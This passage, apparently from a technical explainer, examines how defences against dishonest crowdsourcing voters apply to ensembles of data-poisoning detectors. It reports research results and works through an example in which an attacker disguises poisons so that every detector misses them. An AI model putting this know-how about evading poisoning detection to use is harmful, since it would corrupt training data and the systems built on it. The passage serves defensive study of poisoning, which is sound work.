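The grouping method of Traganitis and Giannakis relies on the pattern that honest voters produce in the table of agreement rates. It first separates this pattern from the table's diagonal and from isolated odd entries. It then tries to write each voter's column as a combination of the other voters' columns, and groups voters whose columns are used in each other's combinations.

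This gives two groups of voters but does not identify the honest one. The defender can assume that the larger group is honest, or choose the group that contains one trusted voter. With a trusted voter, the defender can handle a dishonest majority, provided there are still enough honest voters for their pattern to appear.

In the main test, 60 simulated voters each answered about 20% of 5,000 items with three possible classes. The dishonest voters all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items. On the other half they either told the truth or made independent errors like honest voters.

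When the dishonest voters lied on half of the items and told the truth on the other half, Dawid-Skene's accuracy fell quickly to about 50% as their number grew, as expected if the model adopts their answers, which are right half the time. Majority vote was more accurate than Dawid-Skene until about half of the voters were dishonest. The group method identified the dishonest voters almost perfectly, and the version with one trusted voter was the most accurate method at most shares of dishonest voters.

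When the dishonest voters made independent errors on the other half, Dawid-Skene worked until they were about 20% of the panel, then became the least accurate method. The group method remained accurate, but with 30% of the voters dishonest, it put everybody in one group if the dishonest voters had coordinated on only a small share of the items. This weakness matters for poisoning because an attacker who wants to protect 250 poisons in a large dataset needs to change the result for only a tiny share of the samples.

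Traganitis and Giannakis also used six real crowdsourcing datasets, replacing some voters with simulated dishonest ones. The group method again beat the alternatives for most proportions of dishonest voters. On some datasets, however, its accuracy dipped when only 10% were dishonest. The researchers suggest that their grouping method has trouble with groups of very unequal size.

### Medians and influential voters

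Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* that voters who behave well most of the time can keep a high estimated reliability and still overturn the results on chosen items. They tested two defences on tasks where voters give numbers, such as temperature forecasts, instead of classes. The defences were for methods related to Dawid-Skene that also alternate between estimating the answers and estimating the voters' reliability.

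The first defence replaces the weighted average of the answers with a median, so that a few extreme answers have little effect. For each item, it sorts the answers from lowest to highest, divides them into four or five groups, takes the weighted average of each group and uses the median of these averages.

The second defence leaves out each voter in turn, measures how much the estimated answers change, and permanently removes the voters with the largest effect. To use it, the defender must know that an attack is under way and how many voters are dishonest.

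Both defences reduced the damage. Removing voters worked better than taking the median, but it relied on information that the median did not need. Neither defence was reliable when many voters were dishonest. With 30% dishonest voters, the median defence still left an average squared error of 14.57 on the temperature forecasts, so the attack shifted the targeted forecasts by roughly 3.8 degrees.

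Fang and colleagues did not test these defences on Dawid-Skene, and neither transfers well to poisoning detectors. One defence sorts the answers and splits them into groups. If the answers are only 0 or 1, sorting puts all the zeros before all the ones. With an odd number of equal groups, the middle group then decides the result, so the defence is nearly the same as an unweighted majority vote. The other defence, removing the most influential voters, could do more harm. In the running example, leaving out A changes the posteriors about twice as much as leaving out B and more than eight times as much as leaving out C, measured by the total squared change, so this defence would remove A, the best detector, first.

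### Honest detectors that miss the same poison

A defender who selects and runs the detectors has little reason to fear that they will lie. The problem is that an attacker may design samples that all of them miss. Suppose the attacker in the running example disguises half of the 200 poisons so well that A, B and C flag them no more often than clean samples. The model then gives these results:

| | Prevalence | TPR of A | TPR of B | TPR of C |
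|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated | 1% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| True, over all poisons | 2% | 0.475 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The estimates are correct for the 100 poisons that the detectors can recognise. The other 100 produce the same votes as clean samples, so the model puts them in the clean class and fits the votes perfectly. A fourth detector with the same blind spot would not reveal the error, because the votes would still pass the checks for dependence.

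The defences against dishonest voters are still useful for other problems. Reversing votes helps with a detector whose signal points the wrong way, and removing random voters gets rid of detectors that don't respond to the attack. But when poison is rare, the spammer score, like balanced accuracy, underrates a specialised detector that catches few poisons but hardly ever raises a false alarm.

Group detection works even when the detectors are honest, so it can help with duplicates and shared false alarms. But it needs five independent detectors outside the group, which many defenders won't have. It also can't find the shared misses in the example, because they don't show up in the agreement rates.

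Trusted examples are the most widely useful of these defences. Checking samples that every detector flagged shows whether the positive class contains poison, but to find the poisons that all the detectors miss, the defender must check samples that every detector passed. In the example, all three detectors pass about 68 of the 100 disguised poisons, along with about 6,700 clean samples. A person would have to read about 100 of these samples to find one poison, and would have to recognise it. If 250 such poisons were hidden among ten million documents, they would have to read about 40,000 documents to find one. In a dataset of that size, the defender would do better to look for a new detector that responds to something the attacker did not disguise.
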